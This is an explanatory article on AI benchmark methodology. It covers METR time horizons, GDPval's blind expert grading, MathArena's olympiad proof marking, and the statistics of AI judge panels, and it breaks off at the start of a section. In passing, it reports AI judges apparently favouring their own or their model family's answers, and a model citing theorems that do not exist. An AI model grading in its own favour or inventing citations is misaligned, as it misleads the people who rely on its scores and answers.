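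The post also has an appendix on the modelling behind a capability index, the MCI. In general, an index can rank models by ability without using human times, so errors in those times don't affect it. But an index score means little by itself, whereas anyone can picture a day's work. An index also still needs tasks that the best models sometimes fail.

Some of the new tasks call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results suggest that progress on tasks a program can check has not fully carried over to work that is harder to score. The test-design task will not start to separate stronger models from weaker ones until some of their designs are useful.

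### The trend and the order of neighbouring models

The long-term growth in time horizons is much better established than any single horizon. Moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though that comparison reused the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which is within the original interval.

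ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar conclusion on 29 November by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of METR's adjustments lowered them. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

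The trend is so stable because a constant error in the human times doesn't affect the growth rate. If every time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too. An error that affects only long tasks does change the growth rate, but only slightly over a long period. The horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If METR overestimated the longest tasks' lengths by 50%, and that made the latest horizon 50% too high, the error would account for 0.6 of a doubling, or 8% of the total.

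The same error would matter much more for recent progress. The horizon doubled only twice between GPT-5 in August 2025 (roughly 3 hours) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), and an error of 0.6 doublings is almost a third of that. The claim that progress sped up in late 2025 and early 2026 is therefore much weaker than the claim that horizons have grown exponentially for years. ErnestScribbler also points to a possible bias that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

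Rankings are stable when the models' time horizons are far apart. METR's announcement of version 1.1 lists old and new estimates for seven models, and their order is the same in both. The versions share 155 tasks, however, so this is not an independent check. The sizes of the gaps are less reliable. In version 1.0, the estimate for the later GPT-4 model was 57% higher than for the first, but in version 1.1 it was only 3% higher.

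METR's task set is much too small to separate neighbouring models at the frontier. If both models have a slope of 0.6, every task lies midway between their horizons, and each model attempts each task once, the sample-size formula from the worked example at the start gives about 180 tasks to separate models whose horizons differ by a factor of two. For a 20% difference, it gives about 2,600. Comparing the models task by task would reduce both numbers, but METR has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of the original method, wrote in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

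Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead of o3, since the bottom of its interval is above the top of o3's. It is probably ahead of Opus 4.5 too, because its horizon on the private tasks alone is still about 7 hours, compared with roughly 5 for Opus 4.5. These 228 tasks cannot show whether Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6.

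## GDPval and olympiad proofs: blind scoring by human experts

Much skilled work has no answer key. Two accountants may organise a profit-and-loss statement for the same concert tour differently and both do it well, and many theorems have more than one correct proof. An expert has to read and judge the work, which is slow, and a second expert may well disagree.

Knowing who did the work can also sway a judge. A grader who expects machines to be careless may look harder for mistakes in a machine's report, and one who likes a company's products may excuse its model's mistakes. Blind scoring hides the source to prevent this. An examiner ranking AI systems against each other only has to hide which system produced each piece of work, but one comparing them with people must also hide whether a machine produced it, which is harder.

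### How GDPval compares models with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in fields such as accounting, law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes a professional about 7 hours.

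Human experts grade work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. A grader from the task's occupation reads the request and files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model could take about 2,000 hours of expert time.

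Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. This score counts a tie as a success, and the treatment of ties can change a ranking. Suppose system A wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40, while system B wins 48, ties 4 and loses 48. If a tie earns half a point, both score 50%. A leads 60% to 52% if ties count as successes, but B leads 48% to 40% if only wins count. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate, so two published GDPval scores may not be comparable.

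### How disagreement between experts blurs a ranking

Agreement between judges is how often two of them reach the same verdict on the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues write a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculate

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

where H₁ and H₂ are two graders' verdicts on one deliverable. A win and a tie therefore count as half an agreement. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automatic grader built on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time, and did worse on OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because AI judges tend to favour their own work.

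Two graders tossing coins would agree half the time, so 71% is a modest figure. To see what it does to scores, ignore ties and suppose that every comparison has a correct verdict, which each grader independently reaches with probability c. Two graders then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², and 71% agreement means that c is about 82%. If a perfect judge would give a system a win rate of w, its recorded win rate is

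(1 − c) + (2c − 1)w ≈ 0.18 + 0.65w

A true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.5. A system whose work was better in every comparison would score only 82%, a noise ceiling caused by the graders rather than defective items.

This simple model fits one of OpenAI's own checks surprisingly well. OpenAI showed other experts a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their comparisons, and they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. The simple model predicts 24%, given that GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. Real verdicts are messier, because two experienced professionals may want different things from a report and disagree without either being wrong.

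Extra graders reduce the random part of the disagreement. The table assumes 220 tasks, one deliverable for each and a win rate near 50%.

| Graders per deliverable | Standard error, averaging the verdicts | Highest possible score, averaging the verdicts | Highest possible score, by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 2.6 points | 82% | 92% |
| 5 | 2.5 points | 82% | 96% |

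Averaging the graders' judgments makes the score steadier but leaves the gaps between models compressed, while a majority vote makes the score steadier and widens the gaps. Even with unlimited graders, the standard error would stay at about 2.2 points because of the choice of tasks.

Adding graders does not remove a bias they all share. If every grader slightly prefers glossy slides, using a hundred graders shrinks the error bar but leaves the score just as biased. Blinding does not remove this preference either, because it removes only the biases that depend on knowing the source of the work.

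In the first round, Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by 47.6% to about 39%. With nine verdicts per task, the standard error of that gap is about 3.3 points on the same assumptions, even if a model's three attempts at a task were always equally good, so the lead is probably real. But Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a buyer who cared mostly about correct figures might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

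### Systems that usually beat the professional

By December 2025, scores had risen well past 50%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% against professionals, in a review that includes work by GPT-5.2. As systems improve, the professional's deliverable becomes easy to beat, and disagreement between graders makes the remaining differences between systems harder to detect.

If a perfect judge would give two systems win rates of 90% and 95%, the sample-size formula from the worked example at the start gives about 210 tasks to tell them apart. With graders who are right 82% of the time, the systems score 76% and 79%, and the requirement rises to about 1,270 tasks. That is nearly all of GDPval, and the published part has only 220. Several verdicts per task would help, but comparison with one human deliverable is now a poor way to separate systems that usually win.

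Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as having no upper limit, because a strong model's work could replace the human deliverable as the baseline. This is true of the method, but a score against a fixed human deliverable does have an upper limit. Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge blindly compares models' deliverables with each other. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led it with a rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. Because the judge is an AI, the ratings are not evidence of what human experts would prefer.

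*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) kept the human deliverables but also used an AI judge. The study balanced the order of the deliverables so that a bias towards the first one would not help either side. OpenAI's September tables for GPT-6 Astra contain no GDPval score.

Experts can also write down in advance what a good response must contain. GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test with questions about long professional documents, has 1,275 such criteria, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports scores of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, which leaves far more room for higher scores. But the test covers only 100 documents. If each document has one task, the 5-point gap between first and second is smaller than its standard error of about 6.5 points.

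### How MathArena marks proofs

Mathematical proofs have a firmer standard than business reports because a step either follows or it doesn't, but checking them still takes skill. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking relies mainly on expert inspection, which is costly to scale.

MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich and the INSAIT institute in Sofia, gives models problems from new mathematics competitions. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models four times on each of the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The four markers had belonged to a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one, and they practised on three problems from the year before.

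The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the team wrote one, with 7 points per problem. The first problem is to prove that when n is odd and large enough, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than a given number d. The scheme gives 1 point for a general formula for the digits, 3 for rewriting the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound itself and 1 for finishing the argument, which must include a proof that the number has at most k digits. Two markers independently scored every solution and explained their marks, and the published score is the average.

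In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with anonymous solutions and two independent markers. For another contest, IMC 2025, two markers each graded half the problems and reviewed the other's decisions. This catches slips, but reviewers are less independent when they have already seen a mark.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes two competitions whose official juries marked models' work, with different amounts of blinding. The Putnam jury knew that the solutions came from AI but not which model had written each one. The Miklós Schweitzer jury didn't know that any entries came from AI. Human entrants there also submit PDFs, so the file format didn't reveal which entries were the models'. The Schweitzer arrangement is better for comparing models with people,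 and either is suitable for comparing models with each other.

For USAMO 2026, the team drafted the marking schemes with an AI model, revised most of them heavily, and had three AI judges mark the proofs first. People then reviewed every solution alongside the AI judges' explanations. On the two geometry problems, where some solutions contained pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the AI judges had found every relevant fault. The final 2026 marks therefore depend partly on the AI judges, unlike those from 2025.

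### Marks for proofs against scores for final answers

Many competitions ask only for a number or a formula, which a program can check. MathArena tested the same models on these competitions and on ones that require proofs. The table shows their average final-answer scores and their marks for proofs.

| Model | Final answers | Proofs | Proof competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 38% | IMO 2025 |
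| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 12% | IMO 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 32% | IMO 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | USAMO 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | USAMO 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | USAMO 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | USAMO 2026 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | USAMO 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | USAMO 2026 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | USAMO 2026 |

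In 2025, Grok 4 scored within a point of GPT-5 on final answers but earned less than a third of GPT-5's marks for proofs. Many of Grok 4's first responses gave an answer with hardly any explanation, a weakness that can't be found by checking answers against a key.

The IMO marks reflect both how well a model writes proofs and how well it picks the best of its own drafts. Each model wrote 32 drafts and chose one through a knockout tournament that it judged itself. A marker who looked at some of the drafts estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection.

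The test also had only six problems. GPT-5 led Grok 4 by 11 points out of 42, with a standard error of about 5.6 if the six are a sample of olympiad problems in general. With so few problems, a lead must be at least about 2.6 standard errors to be statistically significant, and this one is about 2. The final-answer tests had 130 problems and clearly separated GPT-5 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not from Grok 4.

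In 2026, the seven models' scores spanned 54 points on proofs and 26 points on final answers. The gaps that were wider on proofs were mostly in the middle of the table. Opus 4.6 was 2 points ahead of DeepSeek-v4-Pro on final answers but 14 points behind it on proofs. The proofs were too easy to separate the strongest models well. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by 10 points on final answers but only 3 points on proofs, which is equivalent to 5 of the 168 marks available over four attempts.

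Ordinary final-answer contests were no longer hard enough either, since GPT-5.5 scored 97% on two of the best known. Its lead probably came from Apex, a set of problems that earlier models had failed. Proofs were therefore better for revealing weak reasoning in mid-ranking models, and hard final-answer questions for separating the leaders. Dekoninck and colleagues say their proof competitions are too small to rank models reliably and can only track the field's overall progress.

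AI models still find proofs hard when the problems come from research. First Proof, a test of ten unpublished problems, released its second round of results in June 2026. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best model scored 6 out of 10. Paid experts met for two days to mark the answers, and accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, much as a journal would. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. Because the test has only ten problems, changing the verdict on one answer changes a model's score by 10 percentage points.

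### What graders can still recognise

OpenAI removed the models' names from GDPval's filenames but didn't change the files' contents, which could still hint at which model produced them. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have inferred the source, but they don't estimate how often.

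After reading a few dozen AI-written proofs, a marker could probably guess which model wrote the next one. MathArena's markers noticed Grok 4's bare answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations of theorems that do not exist. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president, who said that graders found Google's proofs clear and mostly easy to follow. It also quotes a reader who thought one of Google's proofs was good but found OpenAI's version impenetrable.

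In *Proof or Bluff?*, the blinding partly failed because the team added five models after the first round of marking, and their solutions were not fully anonymous. Four of those five took the top four places in the published table, and the only reliable distinction in the table is between them and the rest. Favouritism is still unlikely to explain the gap, because the top four averaged 8 to 12.6 points out of 42 and no other model averaged more than 2. Grok 3, the fifth late addition, was among the low scorers. A detailed marking scheme also makes it hard to award 6 points to an empty argument.

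GDPval provides the best measurement of how much presentation matters. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt telling it to turn every page into an image and check the layout, avoid unusual characters and cut needless words. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points.

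Changing the instructions alone raised GPT-5's score by 5 points, more than half of Opus 4.1's lead over it. Formatting may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work for correctness. The graders had reason to care about formatting, since a client would not want slides with overlapping text.

Layout shouldn't affect a proof's grade, so examiners can standardize it. For USAMO 2026, an AI model rewrote every proof in the same format and cut obvious repetition, and the team checked by hand that the mathematics was unchanged. This hides the original fonts and headings from graders, but they can still see an argument's length and method. Standardizing layout wouldn't work for GDPval, where layout is part of the work being graded.

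Graders' guesses about the source would be weak evidence of bias, because poor work may be easier to identify as a machine's. A better experiment would randomly label deliverables as human or machine work, sometimes falsely, and compare the verdicts on identical work. Any consistent difference would then come from the label.

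## Panels of AI judges: what a second and third judge add

Comparing two pieces of work can take a human expert an hour, but a language model does it in seconds, so many tests of open-ended work rely on AI judges. Because these judges make errors, examiners use panels, in which several models score the same work and the majority or average decides the result. How much a panel improves on one judge depends on whether its members make different mistakes.

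### How an AI judge is run

An examiner who sets up an AI judge has four main choices to make:

1. **The rubric** tells the judge what to look for and what each grade requires.
2. **The format** is either a score for each response alone, often from 1 to 10, or a pairwise comparison. A comparison also needs an order, and careful examiners randomise it or ask for a verdict in both orders.
3. **The number of trials** is how many times the judge scores the same work.
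4. **The aggregation rule** turns the verdicts into one result, usually by majority vote or by averaging.

If two judges compare two systems' answers to 100 questions, and each judge sees every pair in both orders, the examiner needs 400 verdicts. If a judge picks the first answer both times, its verdicts conflict, and examiners often record a tie.

### Faults in a single judge

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from the larger GPT-4o, both of high quality. Each judge compared every pair 50 times in random order and also scored each answer separately 50 times.

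On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own most common verdict on that question. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions. One question reached 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible because a tie counts as a third verdict. The judges also picked winners when their separate scores for the two answers differed little, by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

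Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question test would have 13.6 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse close rankings. The effect on the total is smaller, because flips in opposite directions cancel. At this flip rate, if verdicts are independent and there are no ties, the number of wins has a standard deviation of at most 3.4 between runs.

Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 87% of the time, and the majority of 11 trials matched it 95% of the time. But repeating a comparison only shows what a judge usually decides, which may be wrong.

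The study's evidence on answer order is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan reads as a preference for whichever answer came first. But "A" is also the study's label for GPT-4o-mini's own answers, and Yagubyan acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own model family's work. The order also changed between trials, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than chance.

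Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, avoided the second problem by rerunning identical comparisons ten times at temperature zero. Four judges on Google's cloud platform scored ten models on three benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, the flip rate was 0.13% for the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge and 4.9% for the Gemini 2.5 Pro judge. The Gemini judge's top-ranked models stayed the same in all ten reruns, though some middle ranks changed. For the two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between reruns.

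Changing the judge altered the order of the models more than rerunning the same judge did. The Gemini and Sonnet judges ordered 18 to 29% of the pairs of models differently on Arena-Hard, although a length limit had cut off some of the longer answers, which may have affected this figure. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from model generations, developers' product tiers and public leaderboards. Twelve held in every rerun of the Gemini judge, but only eight held for every judge that tested them. The expected orderings could be mistaken, so a judge that disagreed with one wasn't necessarily wrong.

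AI judges also tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2, one of the three benchmarks, has a version that adjusts for length. This preference may explain one of the two cases in which every judge contradicted the expected ordering.

Judges also differ in how they score their own answers. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test, and then score their own and one another's answers out of 10.

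| Model scored | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

Qwen ranked itself first, though the other judges ranked it last of the three. Its lead was within the margin of error, so the stronger finding is that Qwen could hardly tell the models apart. GPT-5.2 scored itself 1.8 points above Llama, while Llama put the gap at 0.1. GPT-5.2 may have favored its own answers, or it may be better at finding faults in weaker ones. Hiding the models' names would not show which explanation is right, since a model may still prefer its own style.

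### What an independent judge adds

Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time when choosing between two answers. Two judges who vote independently agree on 62.5% of the pairs, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. If a coin toss settles the rest, their overall accuracy is still 75%. The second judge therefore shows which verdicts to doubt but does not make the panel more accurate.

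A third judge can break the ties. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 75% of the time. Real panels fall between these extremes, and the usual measure of where they fall is the correlation ρ between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together.

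When k judges have equally variable errors and the same correlation between every pair, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times that of one judge. For independent judges it would be 1/k. The panel therefore averages out error only as well as a smaller number of independent judges would:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent judges. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.4, or 2.5. The next table shows how this correlation affects accuracy in a simple case where all the judges share one verdict on 40% of the items and vote independently on the rest.

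| Judges | Effective number at ρ = 0.4 | Majority accuracy, independent | Majority accuracy, ρ = 0.4 | Majority accuracy, always erring together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 84% | 81% | 75% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 95% | 87% | 75% |

### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation in a panel of nine models from seven developers. On two sets of 1,000 items, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third set, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the study treated the majority label as correct.

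The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on MNLI, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. To find how well the panel would have done if the judges had voted independently, Kohli recorded how often each judge made each kind of mistake on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated each judge's votes separately at those rates.

| Items | Predicted for independent judges | Actual panel | Best single judge |
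|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction, and the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three sets. The best judge also beat the panel on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two responses, by 95.5% to 92.7%.

Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce the correlation. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9, because their errors became more alike. Methods that weighted the judges by accuracy or estimated their error patterns recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, with one exception. That method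 was unstable, doing better on RewardBench but worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. But even on those easy items, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguity cannot fully explain the shared errors.

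Comparing the panel with its best member is also a little unfair, because the examiner needs the correct answers to know which member is best. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge picked at random would on average.

### Rotating the judges

Panels can also remove individual judges' biases, such as leniency or a preference for a particular model's style. Having five judges score every response costs five times as much as having one. CyclicJudge instead assigns questions to the judges in rotation, so each of five judges scores 16 of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and the total cost is the same as for a single judge.

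Zhu and colleagues treat each score as the sum of the model's ability, the effect of the question, the luck of that response, the judge's bias and leftover noise. If every judge scores the same number of responses, their biases contribute equally to the average and cancel. Assigning judges at random would give some of them more responses than others. They prove that, for the same number of verdicts, rotating the judges gives a variance no higher than assigning them at random or having every judge score the same, smaller set of responses.

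The experiment used ten responses per question from each of the three models, and all five judges scored every response, for 12,000 scores. The researchers then drew smaller samples to imitate each strategy. With five verdicts per question, rotation reduced variance by about 30 to 35% compared with random assignment.

That figure leaves out the variance from the choice of questions, which is the same for every strategy. Including it, using the study's estimates, shrinks the reduction to 8 or 9%. Relying on one judge is much riskier, since a single judge's bias towards different models varied by as much as 1.7 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using several judges instead of one, and rotating them adds a little more at no extra cost.

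The judges' biases cancel exactly only because the statistical model defines them as differences from the panel's average. If all five judges overrate long answers by half a point, that half-point counts as part of the ability of any AI model that writes long answers. CyclicJudge reproduces the full panel's opinion cheaply but does not bring it closer to an expert's.

### When another judge is worth paying for

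A panel is most useful when the examiner doesn't know which judge is best, or when the judges' biases differ and partly offset each other. Disagreement among the judges also helps identify verdicts that need a human check. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the others, so an examiner with little expert time should use it on the items where the judges disagreed.

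Agreement among AI judges is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Nine independent judges of this quality would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on unanimously, but the actual figure was 9.1%. The nine votes carry only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, so treating them as nine independent votes understates the judges' contribution to the standard error by about half.

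Kohli found that the effective number of independent judges settled after about 200 labelled items, so an examiner can estimate the correlation between judges before paying for a large panel. On MNLI, five judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges on average and nine were equivalent to 2.2, so the last four added little.

### Judging systems that are better than the judge

The strongest systems are the hardest for AI judges to rank, because a judge may know less than the system it is judging. Suppose a judge would get 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and 20 wrong, and it marks a response correct if it matches its own answer. System A answers the same 80 correctly and 5 of the other 20. System B answers the same 80 correctly and 15 of the other 20. A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 and on 15 questions that both get wrong. B is the better system but scores 85, because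 it shares only 5 of the judge's wrong answers.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this reversal happens whenever the systems correctly answer every question the judge does, plus some it gets wrong. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, and using its answers as the key for ten leading models scrambled their ranking but did not fully reverse it.

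One remedy is to have experts mark a small sample of the same responses. The examiner takes the AI judge's average mark on a large set and adds the average difference between the experts' marks and the judge's on that sample. This removes the judge's bias, but the size of the correction is uncertain because the sample is small. At best, adding the AI marks makes each expert mark as informative as 1/(1 − r²) expert marks alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the marks, and not the content of the items, can do better.

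They also prove that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. The AI judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed. The table applies the formula to a judge that accurately marks 95% of correct responses and 95% of incorrect ones, assuming an unlimited supply of AI marks.

| System's true score | Score from the AI judge | What 100 expert labels are worth |
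|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 526 labels |
| 80% | 77% | 373 labels |
| 95% | 90.5% | 181 labels |
| 99% | 94.1% | 117 labels |

The same judge is very useful for evaluating a weak system but nearly useless for an excellent one. When a system is right 99% of the time, about five in six of the answers the judge marks wrong are actually right. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when the best models judged much weaker ones.

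The same limit applies to a panel, since the proof covers any pass-or-fail mark, including a majority vote. A panel can avoid the limit only if it agrees with experts more often than the system being tested is right. This is most likely when judging is easier than doing the task, for example when the judge has a reference solution.

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (2025) examines when the right order can be recovered without expert labels. With two grades, such as pass and fail, even weak judges can reveal the true ranking under mild assumptions. In the simplest case, the judge's error rates are the same for every system, so a better system always gets a higher score. The reversal in the example above happens because the judge's errors depend on which system it is marking. With three or more grades, the ranking may be impossible to recover even from unlimited data, unless the examiner knows more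 about the judge. For instance, a judge that marks half of all middling answers excellent and the other half poor gives a consistently middling system the same marks as one whose answers really are half excellent and half poor.

### Judging research proposals

Judging a research plan is unlikely to be easier than writing one when nobody has seen the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers separately scored each group of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test included only pairs of proposals that the researchers were confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

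This left 92 pairs. The team estimates that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%, and almost all the others were within two standard deviations of chance. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test cannot rank the models.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If that figure comes from the same run, the model got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question. A panel of models that all did this would make the same mistake.

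Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance as judges, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A majority vote doesn't help when judges are only guessing, and it lowers accuracy when they are below chance. If three independent judges are each right 45% of the time, their majority vote is right 43% of the time.

A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* also questioned the labels, objecting that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If so, the test compares first impressions, and a low score might not mean poor judgment. A low score is still good evidence that these models cannot yet stand in for the researchers who set the labels.

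### A plain rubric and one good judge

Before adding judges, an examiner can try to improve the instructions given to a single judge. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to do this. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. The others had a model rewrite the rubric, checked a list of required items one at a time, split the rubric into weighted criteria, or used software to optimise the prompt on artificial examples.

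In one study, five models graded school essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The study measured error as the average distance from experts' grades, as a share of the grading scale. A single rubric did best overall. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.10 with the single rubric, 0.24 with weighted criteria, 0.44 with a rewritten rubric and 0.47 with an optimised prompt.

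Checking items separately helped some weaker judges on the biology answers, where a question could have up to 22 required items. It cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.26 to 0.16. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.12 to 0.14, but the margins of error overlap, so that difference is inconclusive. When the list of criteria is long, checking items separately may therefore help a small, cheap judge more than a strong one.

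With the single rubric, GPT-4.1 matched the experts more closely than three non-experts did on the essays, and about as closely on the biology answers. It cost less than a thousandth as much. All five judges were older models without extended reasoning, so the best method could be different for newer judges.

A small average error also doesn't guarantee a good ranking. With the optimised prompts, four of the five judges had the same average error on the DNA-ordering records, 0.188, and the same standard error when compared with a baseline judge. They probably gave almost identical grades, perhaps the same grade to nearly every record. A judge that gives nearly every record the same grade can stay fairly close to the experts on average and still be unable to tell one system from another.

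## Comparing correct solutions once scores no longer differ

Two systems that solve every item get the same score, even if one writes much better solutions. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models without being told whether a model or a person had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the projects' own human-written changes. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

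A pass-or-fail score discards differences between correct solutions. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and five other institutions asked whether the way a model solves easy items predicts how well it does on hard ones. If it does, a saturated benchmark could still help separate models.

### Predicting newer models from older ones

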